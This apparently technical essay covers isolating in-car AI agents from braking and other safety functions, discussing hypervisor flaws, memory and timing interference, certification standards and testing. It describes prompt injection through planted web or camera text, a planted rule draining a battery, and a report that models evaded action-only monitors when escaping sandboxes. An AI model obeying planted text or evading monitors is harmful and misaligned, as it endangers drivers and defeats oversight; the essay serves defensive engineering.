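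Text can reach an agent through its cameras as well as over the internet. UC Santa Cruz's *misleading text can hijack ai enabled robots* (2026) reports that researchers redirected camera-guided AI systems by placing misleading text in the systems' surroundings. Qualcomm's platform gives partners' software access to the driver-assistance sensors, so an agent that uses the outside cameras could read whatever someone has written on a sign.

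*When Coding Agents Get Arms* (2026) considers three sources of harm for agents that control machines: an outsider's text, a user who intends harm, and a user with a legitimate goal who doesn't realise that pursuing it is dangerous in the current situation. Checking who is speaking helps against a malicious passenger but not against a driver who hasn't noticed the danger. The speed check in the lane-keeping example works equally well in all three cases because it doesn't depend on why the agent sent the command.

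### Five boundaries and an independent guard

*Isolation as a First-Class Principle for LLM-Agent System Safety* (Jing, Hu and colleagues, 2026) surveys research on such failures and sorts it by which of five boundaries breaks down first. The boundaries apply to agents in general, and the table adds an example from a car for each.

| Boundary | What has to stay separate | Example of a failure in a car |
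|---|---|---|
| User and agent | The user's words and the system's own rules | A passenger talks the assistant out of a restriction set by the carmaker |
| Agent and tool | A tool's results and instructions to the agent | A search result makes the agent choose a different command |
| Agent and execution | The model's decision and the real action | Software opens a window as soon as the model asks, without a check |
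| Agent and agent | Another agent's message and a trusted order | The assistant treats a booking agent's message as the driver's wish |
| System and environment | Outside content and the agent system as a whole | The assistant obeys text that it sees through a camera |

An agent can fail at all five of these boundaries without leaving its partition, because the boundary a hypervisor enforces is a separate one, between blocks of memory. The allow-lists and speed checks belong to the third boundary, between decision and action. Jing and colleagues argue that software should be able to check, delay or block an action at this point instead of treating the model's output as ready to execute. The other four boundaries determine how many bad commands reach the third.

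Petrovic, Jeddou and colleagues (2026) at the Technical University of Munich put a guard at this point in CyberLLM, a system for finding and responding to security flaws in vehicle software. Before the agent acts, the guard checks in ordinary code that the objective is on a permitted list, that the type of action suits the objective, that every input behind the action came from an authenticated source, and that the action writes only to trusted destinations. A separate language model then judges whether the action serves the objective. It can veto an action the code has approved, but it can't override a rejection.

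That last rule limits the damage if hostile text also misleads the second model, because the fixed checks still apply. The check on sources would have stopped the restaurant's web page from opening the windows. If a car applied that check strictly, it would also stop the agent from setting a route to a charger it had found on an ordinary website. A carmaker would have to decide which commands may depend on unauthenticated text, and could reasonably allow routes but not door locks to depend on it.

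Petrovic and colleagues tested how well CyberLLM finds flaws. Fixed rules found 16 of 47 flaws planted in sample vehicle code, and adding GPT-4o raised this to about 33, with no false alarms on two clean samples. They didn't test how well the guard blocks harmful actions, so their claim that the system never carries out an unsafe action without approval is based only on its design. When the guard refuses an action, CyberLLM plans a stronger response. That may make sense against an intruder, but a driver's assistant shouldn't respond to a refusal by trying something more drastic.

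### Permitted but unwanted commands

A command can pass every check even if the driver never wanted it. Suppose the driver hands a passenger a bottle of water and says "could you open that?", and the agent lowers the passenger's window. The app has permission, the value is valid, the car's speed is acceptable and the voice belongs to the driver. The checker has a record of what the agent requested, but not of what the driver meant. Bouchekir and colleagues found the same limit with ambiguous requests, where their system solved only four of ten tasks on all three attempts. They note that code can confirm that the agent asked a question and received a "yes", but not whether the agent should have asked.

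Carmakers can have the agent ask the driver to confirm every important command. This would catch the misunderstanding about the bottle, but it takes the driver's attention. Gong and colleagues avoided extra confirmation steps in Harness because they considered them distracting. Stappen and colleagues cite research in which drivers' attention took up to 27 seconds to recover after a voice interaction, during which a car at 100 km/h travels 750 metres. They also warn that a busy driver may agree to something they would otherwise question.

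Drivers may also trust the car's screen too readily. MohajerAnsari, Aideyan and colleagues (2026), in *User Perceptions of Deceptive In-Vehicle Infotainment User Interfaces*, showed 49 people manipulative screens from cars and from online shops. Before a short tutorial on such designs, the participants rated the car screens more favourably than the shop screens on ten of eleven measures. The screens mostly concerned privacy and consent to data collection, so this is only indirect evidence about confirming an agent's commands. A confirmation protects the driver only if the question describes the real command. An agent that has followed planted text might ask "Shall I make it more comfortable?" and then open a window. Fixed software should therefore write the question from the command.

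Narrower permissions don't depend on the driver's attention. If an agent's interface has no tool for controlling lane keeping, the agent can't switch it off through that interface, whatever led it to try. The commands the carmaker makes available matter more than the agent's intended purpose. *DrivingBench* (2026) gave general-purpose coding agents an interface to a real Toyota Corolla, and the agents could steer the car because the interface accepted steering commands.

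Even a short list of harmless commands leaves some risk, because their effects can add up. Stappen and colleagues describe a hypothetical attack in which a planted rule runs the heating or air conditioning at full power until an electric car's battery is empty. Each command is within its permitted range, so the carmaker would also need a limit on the total energy the agent can use, or a rule that reserves enough charge to reach the destination.

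How far to narrow the agent's permissions depends on how useful each one is to the driver. Removing its access to lane keeping takes little away, because a driver who wants lane keeping off can use the car's own control. Removing its access to the windows would take away something people often ask for, and mistakenly opening a window at 100 km/h usually just makes noise and startles the driver.

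## Faults and attacks that pass through a partition

An agent limited to harmless commands can still endanger a safety function if the separation between them fails. The hypervisor that separates them is software and may contain flaws. It also cannot give each partition its own power supply, clock, memory chips or cooling, so a problem with any of these can affect every partition on the chip.

### Januscape and other flaws in Linux KVM

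Januscape is a flaw in KVM, the hypervisor built into Linux. According to Red Hat's *CVE-2026-53359*, someone with privileged access inside a virtual machine could crash the host and potentially run their own code on it. An attacker who controlled the host could reach its other virtual machines.

The flaw had been in Linux since 2010. *CVE-2026-53359* (2026), a record published by Spain's cybersecurity institute, INCIBE, notes that an earlier fix for a closely related error did not correct this one.

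Januscape affects only Intel and AMD processors, and only where the host allows virtual machines to run inside other virtual machines, known as nested virtualization (Arnold, 2026, *Januscape vulnerability CVE-2026-53359 mitigations available*). Most car chips use Arm processors, so few cars are likely to be exposed.

But KVM on Arm had its own flaw, which let a virtual machine corrupt the host's memory without any special rights on the host, according to MITRE's *CVE-2026-46316*. OSV's *CVE-2026-46316* (2026) dates the record to 9 June 2026 and rates the flaw's severity at 9.3 out of 10. In November, The Hacker News' *Linux KVM Flaw CVE-2026-99312 Lets Guest VMs Access Host Memory* (2026) reported another flaw, on AMD hosts, that researchers used to read 127 GB of memory at the cloud company DigitalOcean.

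Linux's developers fixed Januscape quickly, but the fix took longer to reach users. Cozystack's *Security Advisory — CVE-2026-53359 ("Januscape")* (2026) dates the corrected kernels to 4 July, two days before the public disclosure. Every current version of the Talos Linux distribution was still vulnerable when the advisory appeared, and on 11 July Arnold listed the fix as pending for all seven affected Ubuntu releases. In the meantime, administrators could turn off nested virtualization, which a car with a fixed set of virtual machines has little use for. UW–Madison's *Cybersecurity Announcement* reported no known attacks at the time.

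Such a fix could take much longer to reach a car. According to the newsletter automotivecloudwatch, carmakers often keep one kernel version for a vehicle programme's whole life, so they don't automatically receive later corrections.

*Monitoring Vulnerabilities in Next-Generation Automotive Operating Systems* (Simon, Hammi and colleagues, 2026) lists the safety certification of hypervisors and operating systems used in cars. The list shows ASIL D for the QNX Hypervisor and several other commercial products, and doesn't include KVM. Januscape shows that an error can survive for 16 years in widely used software whose code anyone can inspect, but because the error is in KVM's own code, it isn't evidence that any of the certified products has the same flaw.

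### Requests from a guest in a QNX-based platform

CVE-2025-47353 is a flaw in a software platform that Qualcomm sells to carmakers. The platform is based on QNX, a commercial operating system that can host virtual machines. According to Qualcomm's record, published by GCVE (2025), a request from a guest virtual machine could corrupt memory in the platform. The record gives a severity of 7.8 out of 10 and mentions no known attacks.

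The record lists 18 affected Qualcomm parts, including the SA8775P. This appears to be the chip in the Arcfox cars, where it runs both the central screen and driver assistance. The record doesn't list car models, so it doesn't establish whether those cars had the flaw.

Qualcomm's *September 2025 Security Bulletin* (2025) lists three other flaws that affected the same platform, two of which involved a guest virtual machine. It also lists a fourth, in a hypervisor. Qualcomm found all four itself and told its customers about them three to six months before publishing them.

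Qualcomm's bulletin of 3 November 2025 covered CVE-2025-47353, and the Canadian Centre for Cyber Security's *Qualcomm security advisory* (2025) urged users to install the necessary updates. Car owners depend on the manufacturer for these updates. In September, Qualcomm said it was sharing patches with manufacturers and referred questions about particular devices to them. The public records therefore don't show which cars have the fix.

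GCVE attributes the flaw to Qualcomm's platform but doesn't specify whether it was in QNX itself or in software that Qualcomm had added, so the QNX Hypervisor's ASIL D certification isn't enough to establish whether the affected software had a safety claim. An assessor should check that a certificate covers the programs that handle a guest's requests as well as the hypervisor beneath them.

### Two computers in the Volkswagen ID.3

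*Back-connect to the connected car* (Serdyuk and Kondikov, 2022) presents three flaws in the Volkswagen ID.3, whose infotainment computer ran Automotive Grade Linux in a virtual machine on a QNX host. One flaw gave the researchers control of the virtual machine and another gave them control of the host, so together they defeated the separation between the two systems.

The third flaw was in a guest system on a different computer, the ICAS1, which contains the car's gateway and has access to critical control units. The researchers first needed physical access to that computer. They estimated that the flaws affected more than 120,000 cars, including some ID.4 and ID.5 models. They demonstrated that they could record conversations, connect to the cameras and control charging, but didn't demonstrate control of steering or brakes.

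The researchers sent Volkswagen their first report in July 2021. They don't say in their slides whether the company fixed the flaws. In 2026, other researchers escaped from a virtual machine in the ID.4's infotainment system, but it isn't clear whether the two cases are related.

Simon and colleagues list no safety certification for Automotive Grade Linux. They list the QNX operating system as certified to ASIL D, but the flaw on the host was in a network service running on QNX, and Serdyuk and Kondikov don't attribute it to QNX itself.

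Carmakers can reduce the risk of such flaws by removing services a guest doesn't need and by choosing a small hypervisor, ideally one with proofs such as seL4's. Neither measure helps against an unknown flaw in the remaining software, but a second boundary, such as a safety island that the host can't reconfigure, can limit the damage.

### Shared power, clocks and memory chips

Partitions on one chip usually depend on the same power supply. When an AI accelerator starts a heavy job, it suddenly draws more current, and the voltage may dip if the supply can't respond fast enough. A small dip can cause a calculation error, and a large one can restart the whole chip. Engineers can give the safety cores separate voltage regulators and add monitors that detect dips. But those regulators may still depend on the same cable or battery as the accelerator, and if that power is lost, a monitor can't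 keep a safety function such as a braking check running.

Software may also be unable to detect a fault in the clock it depends on. If the chip's main oscillator runs at 80% of its proper speed, a timer set for 10 ms goes off after 12.5 ms, but software that measures the delay with the same oscillator still counts 10 ms. An external watchdog, a small circuit that uses its own clock to check for a regular signal from the chip, can detect that the signal is late. It can then restart the chip or alert another computer, but something else has to control the car in the meantime.

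Memory chips hold the hypervisor's tables as well as the partitions' data. In the earlier example, the agent's virtual machine had real pages 800,000 to 2,299,999, and the obstacle check stored the distance to a pedestrian in page 200,000. The table therefore contains an entry for real page 1,248,576, which belongs to the agent. In binary, that number differs from 200,000 by one digit. If a fault flipped that bit in the entry, the agent could overwrite the distance to the pedestrian even though the hypervisor had set up the table correctly.

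Error-correcting memory stores extra bits with each block of data. A common type corrects one wrong bit per block and detects two. Three or more wrong bits may escape detection, and the extra bits don't help if the memory controller sends correct data to the wrong address.

### How AI load can slow a safety function through heat

Zhang and Ma note that small AI computers lower their processor clocks sharply as they get hotter, under rules that outsiders can't see. A program then takes longer even if nothing else uses its core or memory. Zhang and Ma didn't test a car, but the effect on a timetable is easy to estimate.

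A chip's steady temperature is roughly the temperature around it plus its power multiplied by its thermal resistance, the number of degrees it warms per watt. Suppose it is 60 °C inside the computer's housing on a summer day, and the thermal resistance is 0.8 °C per watt. The safety functions and the screens use 25 watts, which brings the chip to 80 °C. The agent's model adds 25 watts, which would eventually bring the chip to 100 °C, but the chip lowers its clock at 95 °C to prevent damage.

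The chip takes time to warm up. If it covers about 63% of the remaining difference every minute, its temperature t seconds after the model starts is:

T = 100 − 20 · e^(−t/60)

After working on an answer for ten seconds, the chip is at 83 °C and still runs at full speed. After 83 seconds of continuous work, such as planning a long trip with many stops, it reaches 95 °C. Suppose it then lowers its clock from 2.0 to 1.4 GHz. The table shows how this affects the 20 ms timetable of two braking checks and one camera check from the section on processor time.

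| Work | At 2.0 GHz | At 1.4 GHz |
|---|---|---|
| Each braking check, 4 million clock cycles | 2 ms | 2.9 ms |
| Camera check, 12 million clock cycles | 6 ms | 8.6 ms |
| Safety work per frame | 10 ms | 14.3 ms |
| Time left for the agent | 10 ms | 5.7 ms |

The frame still has enough time for the safety work, but the existing windows are too short for it. The hypervisor interrupts the braking check after 2 ms, with 0.9 ms of work left. The check resumes in its next window and finishes 10.9 ms after it started, missing its 10 ms deadline. Later checks also start late, so the delay grows until the clock recovers.

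The estimate assumes that the whole running time depends on the core's clock. Time spent waiting for memory may not depend on it, so a real check could slow down less. But the same AI load also makes the checks wait longer for memory. Engineers who measure the two effects separately may underestimate the combined delay.

The slow periods can be hard to reproduce. A lower clock speed reduces the chip's power use, so the chip cools, speeds up and heats again. A short test on a cool workbench may never get the chip hot enough to start this cycle.

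Engineers can measure how long each check takes at the lowest clock speed the chip may drop to, and reserve that much time. In the example, they would have to reserve 14.3 ms of every frame instead of 10 ms. Software outside the agent's partition can also cap the agent's power or pause its model while the chip is still well below 95 °C. But pausing the agent won't be enough if a fan fails or the safety functions produce too much heat. If the temperature keeps rising, the chip may shut down completely to avoid damage, which stops every partition. A safety island with its own clock and power supply avoids some of these problems, but it is on the same silicon and heats up with the rest of the chip.

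### Disturbance errors and timing side channels

Some memory errors depend on how programs use the memory. Memory cells store data as electrical charges in closely packed rows. If a program activates one row many thousands of times within a fraction of a second, it can disturb the charges in neighbouring rows and flip bits there, an effect called Rowhammer. If a neighbouring row belongs to another partition, that partition's data can change even though the hypervisor has blocked every forbidden write.

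An agent's model is unlikely to cause this by accident. The model in Zhang and Ma's test reread its parameters only about 14 times a second, whereas a program written to cause it could access a few memory rows far more often.

Some memory chips refresh rows that are at risk, and error-correcting memory repairs many single-bit flips. Hypervisor designers can also leave unused rows between partitions if they know how the chip arranges its rows. Researchers have found ways around several generations of these protections, so an assessor can't assume that any one of them removes the problem.

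The evidence for cars is indirect. Researchers have caused such bit flips in LPDDR, the low-power memory used in phones, and Nvidia's Jetson boards for robots use newer versions of LPDDR. None of the car attacks described earlier used this method. An assessor would need test results for the exact memory part at the temperatures it will reach in the car.

A program can also learn about another partition without reading its memory, through a timing side channel. If the two partitions share a cache, activity in one changes how long reads take in the other. A program that times its own reads may be able to work out which data the other partition used, and from that sometimes a secret such as a cryptographic key. An attacker who obtained the key that signs messages to the door locks could forge those messages, although the side channel itself doesn't change the braking check's data or delay the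 check.

Some automotive chips have processor cores with a known weakness of this kind. The chip in the ID.3's ICAS1 computer includes Arm's Cortex-A57 cores, according to Serdyuk and Kondikov. Arm has listed this design as vulnerable to Spectre, a family of timing attacks disclosed in 2018. To extract a key from an ID.3, an attacker would first have to run a program on that computer, and software protections may still prevent the attack.

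Cache colouring helps prevent software in one partition from learning another's secrets through a shared cache, and clearing the smaller caches whenever a core switches partitions removes the traces left there. The partitions still share the path to main memory, where software in one can detect the other's traffic. A separate security processor protects keys better, though an attacker who controls the software allowed to request signatures may not need the key.

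### Accidental faults and adversaries

Engineers can estimate how often an accidental fault will occur because its frequency doesn't depend on the effect it would have. An adversary, however, looks for the rare case that causes harm and then repeats it. Accidental faults and attacks therefore need different evidence, even when they affect the same part of the chip.

Suppose a particular pattern of memory traffic makes the braking check late, and in normal use it occurs once in ten billion checks. At 100 checks a second, that is about once every 28,000 hours of driving, or less than once in 90 years for a car driven 300 hours a year. A million such cars would still have about 11,000 late checks a year between them, but one late check may do no harm if the next is on time. An attacker who can produce the pattern at will could make every check late.

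If a main computer and its backup each have a 1 in 10,000 chance of failing during an hour, and the failures are independent, the chance that both fail in that hour is 1 in 100 million. This calculation works for random hardware faults but not for attacks, because an attacker may be able to stop both computers with the same method if they run the same flawed software. Heat and power failures can also stop both at once, so a safety case has to cover such common causes separately.

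Januscape is a rare case that matters mainly because someone can look for it. According to automotivecloudwatch, it was in code that KVM seldom uses unless nested virtualization is on. A long test with ordinary workloads could easily have missed it. Similarly, a program might deliberately cause a longer delay than any that engineers measure while an agent answers typical questions.

The adversary may be an outsider who has taken over the agent's operating system, or someone who steers the agent with planted text. The UK AI Security Institute reported in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) that recent models, when told to escape weak simulated sandboxes, more often evaded a monitor with access only to their actions. A carmaker therefore shouldn't rely on the agent's good behaviour as part of the partition.

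A system can use limits that hold no matter what the agent's software does. A hardware cap on memory traffic, for example, works the same way against a fault and an attacker, provided the attacker can't change its settings.

An agent's ability to attack the host also depends on its rights inside its own virtual machine. Januscape required privileged access there, so an agent that can write programs and run them as an administrator could have used it directly, while one that can only choose from a fixed list of tools could not. Removing administrator rights prevents direct use, but an attacker may gain them through another flaw, as Serdyuk and Kondikov did in the ID.3 when they took over the guest system before the host.

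## Testing a partition and making the case for certification

A carmaker that puts an agent and a braking check on one chip has to convince an assessor that the agent can't make the check fail. The assessor needs a safety case, a structured argument that gives evidence for each step and states the conditions under which that evidence holds. A demonstration in which both run smoothly isn't enough. Car, aircraft and medical standards have different requirements for the evidence in a safety case, and most of their current versions predate agents built on language models.

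### ISO 26262's rules on interference

In ISO 26262, freedom from interference means the absence of cascading failures, in which one element's failure makes another fail, as TASKING's *Freedom From Memory Interference* (2021) explains. The requirement protects the braking check from the agent and not the reverse, so the check may slow the agent down or even crash it.

The standard sorts interference into three groups. The faults in this table come from a summary by AUTOSAR (2024), a partnership of carmakers and suppliers that publishes a common software design for control units. The last column adds examples for an agent.

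| Group | Faults | How an agent could cause one |
|---|---|---|
| Memory | Corrupted content, access to another element's memory, inconsistent data, stack overflow | Its accelerator overwrites the distance to a pedestrian |
| Timing and execution | Blocked execution, deadlock, wrong allocation of execution time, wrong synchronisation | Its model makes the braking check wait for memory |
| Exchange of information | Lost, late, repeated, altered or misdirected messages, a blocked channel | It floods the link that carries wheel speeds to the check |

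The listed faults are only examples, and they don't include contention for memory bandwidth. The closest is the wrong allocation of execution time. A team that works through the list item by item could give the check its full time on a core but overlook memory traffic that slows the check so much that it can't finish in that time.

Without proven separation, all the software must meet the highest safety level that any part of it requires, so an agent running beside an ASIL D braking check would also have to meet ASIL D. The safeguards that keep the parts separate also count as safety-related, so AUTOSAR says engineers must develop them accordingly. A hypervisor that protects an ASIL D function therefore can't be ordinary QM software.

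Engineers look for cascading failures with a dependent failure analysis. According to Analog Devices' *Freedom from Interference*, they go through every part of a design and ask whether an element in a QM channel could make a connected safety element fail. The analysis also covers common causes, which affect both elements at once. If a broken voltage regulator stops both the agent and the braking check, the agent hasn't interfered with the check, although the car still has to handle the loss. But if the agent's heavy workload pulls the voltage down and restarts the check, the failure has cascaded and the claim of freedom from interference is false.

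Common causes of failure matter even more when a carmaker splits an ASIL D requirement between two redundant elements with lower levels. Promwad's *Mixed-Criticality Scheduling on Shared SoCs*, a blog post by an engineering company that sells such work, suggests putting one ASIL B channel on the shared chip and another on a separate monitoring processor. The standard allows this only if the channels are sufficiently independent, so a shared power supply could invalidate the split.

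The 2018 edition of ISO 26262 is still the published one. Part 6, on software, remains current after a review in 2024 (ISO, 2018). Part 9 sets the criteria for elements with different safety integrity levels to coexist and covers dependent failures (ISO, 2018). ISO has marked it for revision. On 14 October 2026, ISO opened a 12-week ballot on a draft of Part 8, which covers supporting processes such as change management (ISO, 2026). In *What to Expect with Version 3 of ISO 26262* (2024), UL Solutions expected the third edition in 2027, with updates for AI.

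### How aviation treats shared processors

Aviation's guidance is much more explicit about shared hardware. *AMC 20-193 Use of multi-core processors* (2022), from the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA), applies when a chip has at least two active cores and the chip or any software on it is assigned level A, B or C. It lists shared caches, memory, peripherals and the chip's internal connections as possible interference channels. The developer has to identify every channel that could affect the software, reduce its effect and verify that the reduction works. The developer has to do the same for any channel discovered late in the project.

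The developer also has to record settings such as clock speeds and memory allocation, and show that the programs' combined demands stay within the chip's capacity even in the worst case. EASA warns that energy-saving features that change a core's speed might be undesirable on cores that run safety-critical software. The same caution would apply to a car chip that slows down when an agent heats it up.

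Robust partitioning means that no partition can alter another's memory or use more than its share of resources or processor time, whatever the other cores are doing. A developer who proves it may test each program and determine its worst-case execution time separately. Without that proof, any program still exposed to interference needs testing on the real chip with all the other software running. For a car, that would mean testing the braking check together with the agent.

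A fixed timetable alone is not enough to get this benefit, because programs on different cores can still interfere with each other, as the tool vendor Rapita Systems notes.

EASA's guidance exempts interactions with a graphics processor controlled by another core, provided that only conventional data buses link the two. An AI accelerator that shares main memory with the braking check doesn't meet that condition.

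The guidance replaced CAST's *Multi-core Processors* (2016), known as CAST-32A, a position paper by certification authorities from several continents. CAST-32A already asked developers to identify interference channels, but according to the FAA's *Certification Authorities Software Team (CAST)* page, CAST papers were neither policy nor guidance. CAST-32A also excluded systems that move programs between cores while running. EASA can accept some of these systems, for example if they only switch between configurations the developer has already qualified. A car could use this approach to give the agent a smaller share of the chip during automated driving.

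The US counterpart is the FAA's *Use of Multi-Core Processors* (2024), which the FAA lists as active. Rapita Systems' *AMC 20-193* describes the two texts as fully aligned. Both describe one acceptable way to comply with airworthiness rules, and developers may propose another. Neither binds carmakers, but an assessor can use the list of channels to fill the gap in ISO 26262's examples.

### Separating software in medical devices

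IEC 62304, the standard for medical-device software, is less specific. According to LDRA's *IEC 62304*, the standard has three safety classes: A if the software can't cause injury, B if it could cause a minor injury, and C if it could kill or seriously injure someone. A manufacturer may give parts of the software different classes if it separates them effectively. For class C, the manufacturer must identify any separation needed to control risks and state how to ensure that the separation works.

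The standard doesn't prescribe a method. The consultancy Johner Institute says that separate processors and memory are usually sufficient, while separation on one processor depends on the risk. It gives the example of one component that calculates a radiation dose and another that checks it. This separation is enough to catch a calculation error, but not enough if the first component can send data that crashes the second. If an infusion pump ran an assistant beside its dosing control, a separate program that reviews each dose would have the same weakness.

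Manufacturers can't lower the class by arguing that an assistant rarely fails, because the standard requires them to assume a failure probability of 1 when they choose the class. Johner Institute confirmed in July 2026 that the 2006 text with its 2015 amendment was still current, and DIN (2026) published a German corrigendum in April based on the same text. A working group is still going through almost 1,500 comments on a draft of the second edition, which may not appear until 2029. IntuitionLabs' *IEC 62304 Edition 2* (2026) reports that the draft would replace the three classes with two levels, and the higher level would cover both B and C.

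### Where AI and cybersecurity standards come in

ISO/PAS 8800, published in December 2024, covers AI whose errors could make a vehicle unsafe. It clearly applies to a neural network that detects obstacles, and it also applies to an agent if the safety case relies on the agent behaving well. A carmaker can hardly show that a general-purpose model bought from someone else will do so.

A QM rating avoids most of this difficulty because the carmaker only has to show that the safety functions keep working when the model behaves badly. That is enough for the braking check if the partition holds. For a command that could itself injure someone, it is enough only if software outside the agent blocks the command whenever it would be dangerous.

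ISO 26262 mentions cybersecurity but deals with malfunctions. ISO/SAE 21434, the 2021 standard for cybersecurity engineering in road vehicles, calls for an analysis of what attackers might want to reach, how they could reach it, and how serious the result would be. An agent adds attack paths, including text planted on a web page and the service that delivers new models. A carmaker that has rated these paths still needs to determine what happens to the braking check if an attacker succeeds.

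In countries that apply UN Regulation 155, a carmaker needs an approved cybersecurity management system before getting a type of car approved, and has to keep monitoring for attacks and vulnerabilities afterwards. The European Union has applied the regulation to all new cars since July 2024. If researchers disclose a hypervisor flaw years after a car goes on sale, the carmaker has to find out whether its cars are exposed. The approval is evidence about how the carmaker manages attacks, but it doesn't establish that the agent can't delay the brakes.

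### A sample safety case

Suppose an ASIL D braking check has its own processor core and a 10 ms deadline, and a QM agent runs on the same chip in a virtual machine with its own accelerator. The hardware caps the accelerator's memory traffic. A gateway that the agent can't reprogram accepts only permitted commands.

The top claim could be that, in this car with this configuration, nothing the agent does can make the braking check violate its safety requirements. The claim is limited to this car and configuration because the evidence may not apply to other cars or configurations. The table divides the claim into parts.

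| Sub-claim | Evidence | Assumptions |
|---|---|---|
| The agent can't change the check's memory or devices | Hypervisor certificate, review of the memory tables, forbidden writes attempted from the agent's cores and accelerator | The hypervisor has no exploitable flaw, and the car loads the tables that engineers reviewed |
| The agent can't make the check late (weakest step) | Calculated limit on the check's running time with the agent's traffic at its cap, stress tests on the real chip | The cap covers the accelerator, engineers have found every shared resource, and no traffic pattern is worse than the ones they analysed |
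| The agent can't disturb the check's messages | Allow-list and rate limit in the gateway, tests with lost, late and altered messages | The gateway sits on every path from the agent to the check |
| The agent can't switch off or mislead the check by command | Hazard rating of every permitted command, tests of the gateway at different speeds | The ratings cover combinations of commands as well as single ones |
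| The agent can't stop the check through power or heat | Dependent failure analysis, power cap, tests at the chip's highest permitted temperature | The power cap works even if the agent's software doesn't cooperate |

The timing step is the weakest because its assumptions are the hardest to confirm. Engineers can check memory protection by attempting a forbidden write and seeing whether the hardware blocks it, but no test that simple establishes how long one program can make another wait for memory. Chip makers rarely publish enough about their memory controllers for engineers to calculate that limit, and engineers can't design a test for a shared resource that nobody has identified.

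Moving the whole check to a safety island removes most of this step, provided that the check needs nothing from the rest of the chip. That condition is much easier to verify. If the check can't be moved this way, the safety case should show the gap. Feakins and colleagues did so in their argument about delayed steering, which they drew in Goal Structuring Notation, a common diagram format for safety cases.

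### What a certificate for a hypervisor or chip covers

Suppliers develop a hypervisor or chip for many customers, so they certify it without knowing which car it will go into. ISO 26262 calls such a product a safety element out of context. The supplier assumes certain uses and records the conditions in a safety manual. ZVEI's *Best Practice Guideline* explains that the manual lists the constraints and the activities required of whoever integrates the product.

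A hypervisor's certificate may cover the code that enforces the memory tables, but the carmaker remains responsible for what the tables permit. The carmaker is also responsible for the settings of the firewalls that Texas Instruments builds into its chips.

Certificates also differ in whether they cover timing. ZVEI distinguishes "silent" software, which doesn't disturb other software's memory under the manual's conditions, from "implicitly safe" software, which also has timing properties. An assessor who reads "free from interference" in a brochure should check whether the claim covers both memory and timing.

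Certification evidence often doesn't cover shared accelerators. Promwad advises carmakers to check the current safety manual for the exact release, the virtual-machine configuration and the path through which the safety function uses an accelerator. A certificate for a hypervisor on one chip may not cover another chip, or a setup in which the agent and the obstacle check share a graphics processor.

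Outsiders often can't check these conditions. CentOS documentation describes the technology behind Red Hat's operating system for cars, but says that only customers get the safety documents, which impose limitations and additional work. A carmaker has to give its assessor the relevant parts of those documents, because the public certificate won't contain them.

### Stress tests and injected faults

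Timing tests start with the braking check running alone. Engineers then add programs that each do nothing but overload one shared resource, such as the cache, the memory or the network. They repeat the tests with several of these programs at once, because the delays can add up. A check that takes 1.1 ms alone might take 1.4 ms beside the cache program and 1.7 ms beside the memory program. Both times fit a 2 ms window, but with both programs running, the check might take 2.1 ms and miss it.

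The tests must run on the real chip in its final configuration. EASA considers simulations less likely to reveal errors, because interference arises in internal mechanisms that only the manufacturer knows in detail. *An Approach to Verification of Interference Concerns for Multicore Systems (CAST-32A)* demonstrates this kind of verification on an NXP T2080 board, starting from high- and low-level requirements.

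Tests should include ordinary agent workloads, but Ripple's failure during direct GPU copying showed that these aren't enough. Tests should also cover the heaviest traffic the hardware allows, long prompts, a hot chip and the chip's lowest clock speed.

In fault injection, engineers deliberately cause the failures that the safeguards should handle. They can attempt forbidden writes, crash the agent's operating system, restart it repeatedly, or drop and alter messages. Each time, they confirm that the safeguard responds and that the braking check still finishes on time.

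Testers have to attempt forbidden writes from every device that can reach memory, including the accelerator, because, as AUTOSAR notes, a memory protection unit inside a processor core may control only that core's accesses.

AUTOSAR specifies checksums, counters and identifiers for messages, and tests should confirm that the receiver uses them correctly. One of its formats has an 8-bit checksum, so about 1 in 256 randomly altered messages would still match. A newer format for long messages uses 32 bits, which reduces this to about 1 in 4 billion. These checks are for accidental faults. An attacker who knows the format and identifier can calculate a valid checksum, so commands from the agent also need protection with a secret key.

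### What watchdogs can and can't catch

The tests will miss some timing faults, so the car needs to detect them while driving. AUTOSAR's watchdog manager receives a signal whenever a program passes a marked point in its code. It can count the signals over a period, measure the time between two points, or check that the program passes the marked points in the right order.

Each method misses some failures. If the braking check should run ten times in 100 ms, counting the runs can show that the check has stopped, but not that one result came 5 ms late. Measuring the time from start to result detects the late result, but only after it arrives. If the program hangs before reaching the second point, AUTOSAR's time measurement doesn't detect the failure, so engineers have to combine the methods.

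Measuring the delay also doesn't show what caused it. An unrelated program may make the braking check late, so AUTOSAR's operating system limits each task's running time as well. These limits don't prevent delays caused by programs sharing memory.

The watchdog manager can notify the affected program or restart the control unit, but a restart takes time and doesn't speed up the late result. Aviation guidance suggests a safety net, a way to detect and contain failures independently of the processor at fault. In a car, this could be another computer that keeps basic braking available, and it has to take over before the delay becomes dangerous.

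### How little an hour without a miss establishes

Suppose a safety function runs 50 times a second and misses no deadlines during a one-hour stress test. That is 180,000 jobs in a row without a miss. If each job has the same probability p of being late, independently of the others, the chance of this result is:

(1 − p)^180,000

This chance falls to 5% when p is about 1 in 60,000, or about 3 misses an hour, so the test rules out only higher rates at 95% confidence. After h hours without a miss, the upper limit is roughly 3/h misses an hour.

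ISO 26262's target for ASIL D is fewer than 10⁻⁸ dangerous random hardware failures per hour. The standard sets no such rate for software, and one missed deadline doesn't necessarily cause an accident. But showing with 95% confidence, through testing alone, that the software misses no more than 10⁻⁸ deadlines per hour would take 3 ÷ 10⁻⁸ = 300 million hours without a miss, or about 34,000 years on one chip. A single miss would raise that to about 474 million hours.

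The calculation assumes independent, identically distributed trials, meaning that one job's result doesn't affect another's and the probability of a miss never changes. Jobs that share a chip with an agent don't fit this assumption well. If the agent spends ten seconds on each answer, 500 consecutive jobs run during the same answer and may all be late for the same reason. An hour contains only 360 separate answers. The test still allows about 3 bad answers an hour, but each could delay up to 500 jobs, so the limit rises from 3 late jobs an hour to 1,500.

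Cars on the road will also meet conditions that the test didn't include, such as a hotter day or an attacker who has found the worst traffic pattern. In a year, a million cars driven 300 hours each would accumulate 300 million hours, but their drivers would be the test subjects, and the carmaker couldn't change anything relevant during that time. Testing therefore works better as a check on a calculated time limit than as a substitute for one. If a job exceeds the limit even once, the calculation is wrong.

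### What changes when the carmaker replaces the model

Carmakers will want to replace an agent's model often, and a new model can invalidate timing evidence even if the safety code stays the same. It may read more data for each token, run for longer or use the accelerator differently. It may also choose different commands. Feakins and colleagues cite research in which further training on apparently harmless data had unintended effects on a model's behaviour, so even a small update needs testing.

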